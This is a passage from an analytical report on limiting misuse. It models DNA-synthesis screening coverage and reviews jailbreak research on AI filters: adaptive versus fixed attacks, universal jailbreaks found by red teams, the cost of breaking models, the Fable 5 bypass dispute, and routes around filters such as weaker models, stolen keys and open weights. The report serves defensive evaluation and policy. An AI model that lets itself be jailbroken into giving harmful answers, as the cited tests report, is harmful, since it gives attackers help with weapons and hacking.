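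| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance of success if half of catches end the campaign | Chance of success if a tenth do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 60% | 63% | 89% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 90% | 32% | 70% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% |

Raising coverage reduces an attacker's chance of success more when coverage is already high, as IFP found. In the last column, going from 10% to 20% coverage lowers that chance by about one percentage point, while going from 80% to 90% lowers it by nine. At low coverage, an attacker whose order is caught will probably find an unscreened supplier on the next try.

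But in this version the curve bends gradually, with no sharp change at 50% or 60%. IFP's sharper improvement presumably comes from deterrence and policing, which IFP varied along with coverage and effectiveness. If nobody is deterred at 50% coverage but half of would-be attackers are at 80%, the share who succeed in the middle column falls from 71% to 22%. Without deterrence, it falls only to 44%. The results therefore depend a good deal on how quickly deterrence grows as more suppliers screen, which nobody has measured for people who want to build biological weapons.

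Police follow-up matters about as much as screening coverage. At 80% coverage, an attacker's chance of eventually getting a dangerous order through is 44% if half of the caught orders lead to the attacker being stopped, and 80% if only a tenth do. Monrad and colleagues still want to develop ways of passing warning signs to law enforcement, which suggests that police follow-up isn't yet as reliable as the model assumes.

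The model also assumes that attackers don't know which suppliers screen. If they have a 50% chance on each try of identifying one that doesn't, the 44% rises to 78%. If they can always identify one that doesn't screen, coverage makes no difference until it reaches 100%. Roughly 200 companies sell synthetic genes, so 80% coverage would leave about 40 that don't screen.

IFP therefore opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, even though a list would bring them business. This is hard to reconcile with rules that require scientists to buy only from approved suppliers, since the scientists have to know which suppliers are approved. A law that covers every supplier in a country avoids the problem, because an attacker has to assume that any of them might be screening.

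In a note, the paper describes 80% as more of a target than a threshold, and says that 75% would already be much better than 30%. It also says that some risk remains even at 80% or 90%. The published curve covers only one way of obtaining the material, so it doesn't account for adversaries switching to another. The model is weak as a forecast of how much risk a given law would remove, because its results depend on guessed probabilities. It is more convincing as an argument that coverage, detection and uncertainty all have to be good at the same time.

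### Is DNA screening like a hidden car tracker?

IFP supports its case for partial coverage by comparing it to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one. IFP says auto theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars carried it.

The original research supports this. Ayres and Levitt's *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998) found that auto theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack arrived, and more modestly in the rest of the state. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary by NBER, the US research organisation that issued the study, gives falls of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. These are total declines since LoJack was introduced, so other causes may have contributed. But rates of other crimes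 didn't change much, which makes a general fall in crime a less likely explanation.

Ayres and Levitt also explain that a visible precaution such as a deadbolt may send the thief next door, while a hidden one protects the neighbours too. That fits IFP's argument that attackers shouldn't know who screens.

If trackers in 2% of cars can cut theft by a large fraction, why does screening by 10% or 20% of DNA suppliers achieve almost nothing in IFP's own model?

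Putting trackers in only 2% of cars probably works against thieves because they steal many cars and run the risk each time. At that coverage, a thief who steals 100 cars has an 87% chance of taking at least one with a tracker. Someone who needs a single successful DNA order may run the risk only once, and if screening covered 2% of orders, they would almost certainly get away with it.

The consequences of being caught also differ. A tracker leads the police to a stolen car, often with the thief or a whole workshop nearby, and IFP says this often broke up entire criminal operations. A DNA supplier that catches an order has found only a suspicious customer, who may not have broken any law and may have an innocent explanation. In the retry formula, *s* is therefore high for a tracker and low for a refused order, unless the supplier reports the order and someone investigates.

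A car thief also wants a modest profit and can switch to safer work, whereas someone set on mass murder may accept a much higher risk. So the LoJack results are good evidence for keeping attackers uncertain and following up on what screening finds, but weak evidence that low coverage would help much. The IFP model also predicts little benefit from low coverage.

### Who has to screen now

Until recently, the US government mostly asked suppliers to screen without checking that they did. It issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A framework published in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, but suppliers only had to declare that they did. According to IFP, later covert tests showed that some suppliers that claimed to screen didn't do it well enough. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement for the framework and gave officials 90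 days to write it.

The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must also come from certified suppliers. The policy will be phased in and takes full effect in October 2027.

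Certified suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will run its own adversarial tests of the software and the suppliers. Researchers can lose their funding for violations and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

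This should improve the software and the response to warnings, because independent tests replace suppliers' own declarations and reports to the FBI make it more likely that a caught order leads to an investigation. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Endy also points out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

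The effect on coverage is less certain. The policy binds people who take federal research money, but not private laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. More importantly, an attacker needn't be a grantee. The policy protects the public from an attacker without federal funding only if suppliers that become certified to keep their federally funded customers also screen their other customers. NTI says that they might, but that nothing requires them to.

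This kind of spillover is plausible because federal grantees and contractors buy a large share of the synthetic DNA sold in the United States, so suppliers want their business. IFP spoke to at least one foreign supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. Suppliers might also decide that running both a strict and a lax screening system isn't worth the trouble. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for either.

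Two bills in Congress would close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. It would require every supplier selling to US customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In mid-November, NTI was urging sponsors to merge the bills and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

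Mandatory screening of DNA orders has unusually wide support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA makers. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped organise the letter and describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already screen have a commercial as well as a public-spirited reason to support a law, since it would impose the same costs on their competitors.

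Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that the European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. They expect it to be adopted in 2027. Britain has published guidance but doesn't enforce it. New Zealand's bill has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

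A US screening law could also affect foreign suppliers, which would have to screen to keep selling to US customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that those customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and suggest that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. IFP's target, however, is a share of companies, not of orders. By IFP's count, about 70% of the companies that sell synthetic genes are in the United States, China and the EU. Even if all three passed laws and every company in them complied, coverage would reach 80% only if about a third of the companies elsewhere screened too.

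## How well do AI filters hold up when testers adapt?

The best-defended AI models now stop almost every attack from a fixed list. They do less well against testers who read the refusals and try again. By December 2025, the British government's red team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

There are many more test results for AI filters than for DNA suppliers, because a tester can send a model hundreds of thousands of requests without waiting for deliveries. But each group of testers defines success differently, so their figures can seem to conflict when they don't.

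### Fixed lists and attackers that respond

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on the same 7,826 harmful requests, in ten categories ranging from malware and fraud to hate speech and copyright infringement. The study first appeared in June 2026 and covered Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, later added Fable 5.1.

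In the fixed tests, software put each request into six ready-made disguises, regardless of the model's replies. In the adaptive tests, a second AI model acted as the attacker and rewrote each request based on the replies. Franco also ran an intermediate test, in which the attacking model reworded the request once without seeing any reply. No human expert took part in any of the attacks.

| Kind of test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
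|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One rewording, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Adaptive search succeeded more often than the fixed tests, but the gap is somewhat smaller than the rates per attempt suggest. Per attempt, it succeeded about 140 times as often against Fable 5 and about 50 times as often against Opus 4.8. But Franco counts each disguise as a separate attempt, so the fixed tests made six attempts per request, while the adaptive search made one, which could include several rewrites. Only 17 of the fixed attempts on Fable 5 worked, so they succeeded on at most 17 of the 7,826 requests, compared with 393 for the adaptive search. Counted by request, adaptive search therefore succeeded at least 23 times as often against Fable 5 and at least 8 times as often against Opus 4.8.

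Retrying helped the attacker less than the simple retry formula predicts. About half of the successes against Fable 5 came at the first of the search's three steps. If each later step had been as likely to work as the first, the search would have succeeded about 50% more often. Evidently some requests get through quickly, while others are still blocked after repeated rewrites.

The rates also depend on how success is judged. During each attack, an automatic scorer flagged answers that looked harmful. Five AI models, each from a different company, then reviewed the flagged answers, and Franco counted a success only if at least four classified the answer as harmful. In the adaptive and rewording tests on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this review ruled out between 40% and 85% of the apparent successes.

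The failure rates depend heavily on how many of the five judges must agree. For the adaptive search and the single rewording combined, Opus 4.8's rate is 10.4% if one judge is enough, 5.8% if it takes four, and 1.4% if it takes all five. Much of the drop from 5.8% to 1.4% is due to one judge that was far stricter than the others. Fable 5 did best of the three models under every rule, so its first place is more trustworthy than any single percentage. The panel never saw answers that the scorer had failed to flag, and no person has checked the panel's verdicts on a large scale.

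Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in the adaptive search mostly because it replied to fewer requests, 56% in these tests compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, the search succeeded about equally often, 9.7% of the time for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that a model can score well on such a test without being harder to break once it replies.

For stopping misuse, though, a refusal is as good as an attack that fails later, so 5.0% is the more relevant figure for Fable 5. It's unclear how many false positives come with the extra refusals, because the test included only harmful requests.

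Fable 5.1 had a failure rate of 8.2% on the two tests that all three models faced, compared with 2.7% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. He still concludes that Fable 5.1 did worse, but he doesn't vouch for the size of the difference. If he is right, a developer can't assume that a filter's results will hold for the next version, even a closely related one.

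An average over ten categories is also a poor guide to the worst kinds of misuse. Against Fable 5, the adaptive search succeeded on only 0.6% of requests in cybersecurity, where Anthropic had put much of its effort, but on about 10% in the model's weakest category. Against Opus 4.8, the cybersecurity rate was 11.4%.

Franco didn't model the output filters and monitoring that surround a model in live use, and says they would lower the rates. But a skilled person would presumably do better than an automated attacker limited to a few steps. The 5% is best read as what a short, automated attack achieved against part of the defences.

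### Ten minutes, then seven hours

Someone with a serious project needs reliable answers to a series of related requests, which a universal jailbreak provides. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two years of attempts to find such jailbreaks. The institute's red team found one for every system it tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information that was nearly as accurate as the answers of a similar model with no safeguards.

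The institute attacked two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the older model and more than 7 hours to break the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

The fortyfold improvement comes from one measurement on each of two models. The testers broke the older model with a weakness that was already public, but had to invent a new jailbreak for the newer one. Much of the difference may be due to whether a known attack still worked. If the older model's developer had fixed that one weakness beforehand, breaking the model might also have taken hours.

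The same model can be strong in one domain and weak in another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, described a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harmful request. He thinks this explains why people can post embarrassing answers from a model on social media days after its system card made it look very robust, since they are attacking different parts of the model from those tested for the card.

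The gap has two causes. Developers often train an extra classifier for one kind of misuse, which does nothing to stop other kinds. The institute also points out that a domain with few legitimate uses is easier to defend, since the developer can block more requests without upsetting many people. Protection can be uneven even within a domain. The institute's testers sometimes got an answer to a forbidden request just by asking.

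The strength of safeguards varies almost as much between companies as between domains. Davies said the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about 5 hours. Open-weight models are weaker still, because users can remove the safeguards.

In a public competition in which people attacked a range of models, more capable models resisted slightly better, but nowhere near 40 times better. The institute compared each model's resistance with its score on a hard science exam and found an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in exam scores account for only about 10% of the differences in resistance.

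The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences. This seems right, though the evidence is less direct. The R² rules out capability as the main explanation, at least on that exam and in that competition, but it doesn't measure companies' effort. The evidence that effort matters is that particular models improved after their developers added classifiers and new kinds of training, and only in the domains where they had done so.

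Two newer results suggest that the strongest systems can still be broken, though not easily. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier test took seven hours but covered a different domain, so the two figures don't show whether safeguards improved or got worse.

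Davies said that each time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he thought the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. A constant six or seven hours could therefore mean either that safeguards had not improved or that they had improved about as fast as their attackers.

### What $58 buys

The number of hours an expert needs to break a model's filters depends on the expert. FAR.AI tried to avoid this problem in July 2026 by running the same automated attacks on four companies' leading models and estimating what each model would cost to break. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

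They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Their toolkit randomly combined known jailbreak components into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer then put together another 500 by hand. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, they tested an attack on all 72 requests in a domain only after it had passed two smaller trials.

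| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the four | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Next weakest | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cost is roughly the number of attacks an adversary would have to try multiplied by the cost of each try. With 63 successes in 1,000, about one random attack in 16 works on the weakest model, so the $58 cost comes to less than $4 a try. On the next weakest model, one in 56 works, at about $5 a try. The published calculation also corrects for attacks that largely duplicate each other. Timm and colleagues say that other ways of estimating the cost change the dollar amounts but not the ranking.

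An adversary would also need the toolkit, which took a research group time and skill to build and isn't included in the price. The graders checked whether answers were specific, on topic and contained the kind of harmful detail the request called for, but not whether they were correct. Some of the 63 jailbreaks might therefore have produced convincing but wrong answers, although Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that jailbreaks degrade a model's answers less as models become more capable.

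For the two stronger models, $14,000 is a lower bound on the price of a jailbreak, because nobody found one. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work. An adversary trying them at random would then need more than about 330 tries on average, and multiplying that number by the cost of a try gives the lower bound. The true price could be $15,000 or $15 million, or no attack of this type might work at all.

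The bound therefore depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If it had run 10,000 random attacks and all had failed, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same safeguards. Comparing $14,000 with $58 shows only that the best models are at least 240 times as secure as the worst, and only against attacks drawn from this toolkit.

That restriction matters a great deal, because the toolkit contained no adaptive attacks, which learn from a model's replies. Timm and colleagues deliberately left them out and plan to add them in a later edition. The leaderboard is therefore a large, well-designed example of what Franco calls a fixed test, and Franco found that adaptive attacks did at least eight times better than fixed ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and mentions that FAR.AI also held back some attacks it knew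 about.

Errors by the automatic graders are another reason for caution about the zeros. Timm and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with human ones on 600 responses. The graders counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes. If they missed successes at that rate everywhere, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the three-quarters mark. To reach that mark on average, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests. The misses may be concentrated among vague answers, in which case the effect is smaller. Even so, a result of "no universal jailbreak found" may miss some attacks that would work well enough for an adversary.

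On the two weakest models, expert-built attacks were universal far more often than random ones. The share rose from 6% to 77% on the weakest model and from 2% to 46% on the next weakest. If each try cost the same as before, finding a jailbreak would cost about $5 for one model and $11 for the other, plus the expert's fee. The published prices assume that the adversary picks attacks at random, which few experienced people would do.

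But the expert mostly succeeded where random search had already done well. Across the ten combinations of weak model and domain, the expert's success rates and random search's had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. So simple automated testing seems to be a good way to find where a filter is weak, though it badly underestimates how weak the filter is.

The expert made no progress against the two stronger models. That makes the zeros more impressive, but this was one person with 500 attacks built from the same components. OpenAI reports a much larger search, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 automatically. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, $14,000 would pay for about 2% of that. A developer that searches on this scale has a good chance of finding and fixing the attacks that a $14,000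 search would find, which may partly explain why FAR.AI found none.

Timm and colleagues also tested Opus 4.8 and again found no universal jailbreak, but Franco's adaptive search got harmful answers from the same model on 8.5% of requests. These results can both be right because Franco let the attacker tailor its approach to each request and counted every request separately, while Timm and colleagues looked for a single method that worked on most requests about weapons or hacking.

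### Anthropic's filters and the Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic's first classifiers blocked 95% of the jailbreak attempts in one test, but human testers kept finding ways past them. Davies said his team worked with Anthropic on the classifiers, found and reported a number of attacks, and helped fix the weaknesses those attacks exploited. The 95% rate was therefore not fixed, and a long series of repairs followed that test.

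Anthropic began using the classifiers with a public model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with its ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues credit both companies' strong results in 2026 to more than a year of such work.

The second generation of classifiers also wrongly flagged only about an eighth as much live traffic as the first, and it cost far less to run. But for Fable 5, Anthropic accepted many more false alarms in return for a stricter filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company doubled the number of staff working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch and set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The company calls this band of deliberate false positives a safety margin. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter should reach only requests that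 pose little danger.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the first jailbreak claim came almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that an AI hacker said he had broken the model with prompts alone, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

A more serious dispute followed within days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the US government learned of their report, it issued an export control order on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for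 everyone.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every other model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work that its safety margin would normally have blocked.

Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, with its two newest products off the market, but at least one outsider agreed with it. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and said she wasn't being paid. According to Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, she considered the prompts to be defensive requests of the kind people make when they find, fix and test bugs. She thought developers couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at that work.

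Anthropic's argument still has a gap. Showing that weaker models can find the same flaws proves that those particular answers did little harm, but the method might still have produced more dangerous ones if someone had kept going. Anthropic also says the technique revealed none of the advanced abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but this doesn't prove that further attempts would have failed to reveal them.

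The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which is broadly consistent with Moussouris's argument.

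The 99% result applies to one known technique, after the developer trained a classifier specifically to stop it. It is in the same category as the results from Franco's fixed tests and the patched DNA-screening tools, whose developers also knew what they had to catch. An adversary who has never heard of the Amazon method, or who knows it no longer works, will try something else.

### How bad is a given jailbreak?

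The dispute lasted nearly three weeks, partly because there was no agreed way to rate the bypass's severity. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting a scale. Their early version grades jailbreaks for cyberattacks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times worse than the one below.

Anthropic proposes to grade a jailbreak by adding up scores on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could learn about it. Reviewers may raise the grade if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

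A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing they couldn't get elsewhere rates CJS-0, whatever the answers to the other three questions. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today rates CJS-0 because every scanner already detects it.

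By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would probably also rate CJS-0. The government had treated it as grounds for taking two models away from foreign users. A shared scale might have prevented that, or at least narrowed the argument to what other models could do.

Grading a jailbreak by what it makes newly possible is a sensible way for one company to decide how urgently to respond, but it works less well as a measure of total danger. If every company's models become better at finding vulnerabilities, the baseline rises, and the same jailbreak gets a milder grade even though attackers have more help than before. The scale also leaves out the false positives that a fix creates, which in this case affected programmers doing ordinary work.

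Anthropic wants Fable 5's filter to block requests to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but to allow much other vulnerability research because defenders need it. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. In between are riskier activities that professionals do every day, such as testing a client's network by attacking it. Anthropic blocks these for now because it can't yet tell who has permission. A test that counts every answer about hacking as a failure will therefore give Fable 5 a worse score than one that counts only the answers Anthropic meant to block.

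### Why hours and dollars aren't a catch rate

How much misuse filters stop depends on how long would-be misusers keep trying, so a rise in the red team's time from 10 minutes to 7 hours does not by itself show that filters now stop most misuse. Suppose half of all would-be misusers give up within 10 minutes. If another 45% would give up within 7 hours, the stronger filter raises the share who are stopped from 50% to 95%. If only another 5% would give up in that time and the rest would carry on for weeks, the same 40-fold improvement in the red team's results raises the share from 50% to 55%.

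The example also assumes that every misuser works at the speed of a government expert. Most would be slower, and many would never succeed, so the filter could stop more people than we would estimate from the expert's hours. But others could use a jailbreak that someone else found. If one person spends $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the cost is $14 per person. Sharing may therefore leave hardly anyone deterred, even if the full cost would deter nearly everyone acting alone.

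Hours also don't convert neatly into dollars. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the 7 hours in the institute's test come to $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,000 minimum for the two strongest models. The institute tested earlier systems, so this isn't a direct comparison, but the two figures could both be right even for a single model. FAR.AI's figure is the cost of searching blindly through known techniques, whereas the institute's experts were free to invent new ones, and someone who can do that might spend less than $14,000.

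Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. Attack time and FAR.AI's price are still useful for comparing models that the same people attacked at about the same time. Comparisons across several years are much weaker because the attackers' tools and skills also change.

Neither measure includes how long a jailbreak keeps working after someone finds it. If a jailbreak takes 7 hours to find and lasts 30 days, an attacker spends about 1% of the time searching and the rest with access to the model. Cutting the search to 10 minutes would barely help them. If the developer notices and closes each jailbreak within an hour, the same attacker has to work 7 hours for every hour of access, and is locked out almost 90% of the time. Anthropic has said it is setting up a team to watch its main channels for reported jailbreaks around the clock, and will begin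 deploying fixes for the most severe ones as soon as it confirms them. Those channels only help with jailbreaks that somebody reports, and attackers have good reason not to report theirs.

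## What misuse never meets a strong filter?

A filter protects only the service it runs on, and people who misuse AI often use another service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes spying, fraud, weapons work and other misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases involved Fable 5 or the Mythos models. The rest involved other Claude models, which generally had lighter safeguards.

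### Other ways in

Some people switch to a commercial service with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI estimates that the hardest leading model to break costs at least 240 times as much to break as the easiest. Anthropic saw staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai, make such a switch. They had tried to collect Fable 5's answers on hacking to train their own model, but Fable 5's safeguards spoiled the results. They then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

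The weaker service can also belong to the same company. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude to plan risky experiments on bird flu. Its classifiers blocked such work on stronger models, so all of it ran on two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model would have given. The filter limited how useful the AI was to the project but didn't stop the project.

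Others use stolen or shared accounts. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a kind of password that the model's developer also uses for billing. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and a reseller who served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account.

Classifiers still score every request made with a stolen key, but the thief avoids most of the penalty for misuse. If the developer closes the account, the victim loses it and the thief moves on to another key. An identity check also does little if the rightful owner has already passed it.

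Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that a harmful project can also consist of requests that each look harmless. A filter that judges each request alone may therefore miss the project.

The largest gap is open-weight models, which have no outside filter. Developers train some of them to refuse dangerous requests, but this training isn't very thorough, and users can remove it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models on biology questions written by experts. The most cautious closed model refused almost all the dangerous ones, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

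### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models would matter less if they were years behind, but on current measurements the lag is about four to seven months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each open-weight model with the closed models that had performed about as well. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the same models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on a wider range of abilities and got a similar result (CAISI, 2026). The research group Epoch AI keeps its own indexes and lists its findings by date in *Open-weight models*.

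| Who measured, and when | What they measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

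AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests than AISI's, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

The lag could grow, though. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was still well behind the best American models. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of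 ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

The gap also varies by skill. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Kimi K3 had a median error of 385 kilometres when guessing where a photo was taken, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview. The errors were much closer when the models inferred where people lived from their online posts, at 26 kilometres for Kimi K3 and 20 for Mythos Preview. For biology, SecureBio cites a lag of around four months, but that figure describes models' capabilities generally and may not hold for laboratory work.

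Cost is unlikely to keep many people from using open models. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year.

### A filter buys time

Once someone releases a model's weights, nobody can take them back. A filter on a closed model therefore delays access to an ability only until a model with released weights has it too.

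Suppose a closed model introduces a new ability, people try to misuse that ability at a steady rate over the next two years, and an open-weight model offers it after six months. A filter on the closed model that catches 95% of misuse can stop at most 24% of all the attempts, because three quarters of them come after the open release. Raising the catch rate to 99% increases that maximum to only 25%. If the open release instead comes after eight months, the 95% filter can stop at most 32%.

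Even these figures hold only if the people the filter stops never try again. If they all wait for the open model, the filter only delays their misuse, by three months on average.

A delay can still prevent harm if defenders use the time. If a closed model can find a certain kind of software flaw six months before an open one can, its developer can let software companies use it to find and fix those flaws first. The filter still provides this delay as models improve, since the newest closed models always have some abilities that open models don't yet have.

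### What the threat reports show

The best public view of real misuse comes from the reports OpenAI and Anthropic publish on people they have caught. A large share of that misuse is hacking. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them had used AI to build attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

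Anthropic's September 2026 cases are more varied. A cell in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI dating personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a religious affairs intelligence office in China replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that used an AI assistant for thousands of investigations a month.

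Sometimes a blocked request first alerted investigators to wider unauthorised use. In May 2026 a classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application for risky research on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic doesn't say that any of them intended harm.

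In other cases, companies detected or identified misusers through evidence from outside the filter. Anthropic credits internal investigations with finding all four of its cases of weapons development, though its safeguards had blocked many of the Yemeni cell's requests. It found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside research project. OpenAI (2025) linked a group of malware developers to Russian-speaking criminals partly because the developers had posted evidence of their work on Telegram.

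The usual response was to ban the accounts, but the bans often didn't last. The operator of the platform for life scientists was back within days, and then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. The Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. Its one known test flight appears to have failed, but not because of the ban.

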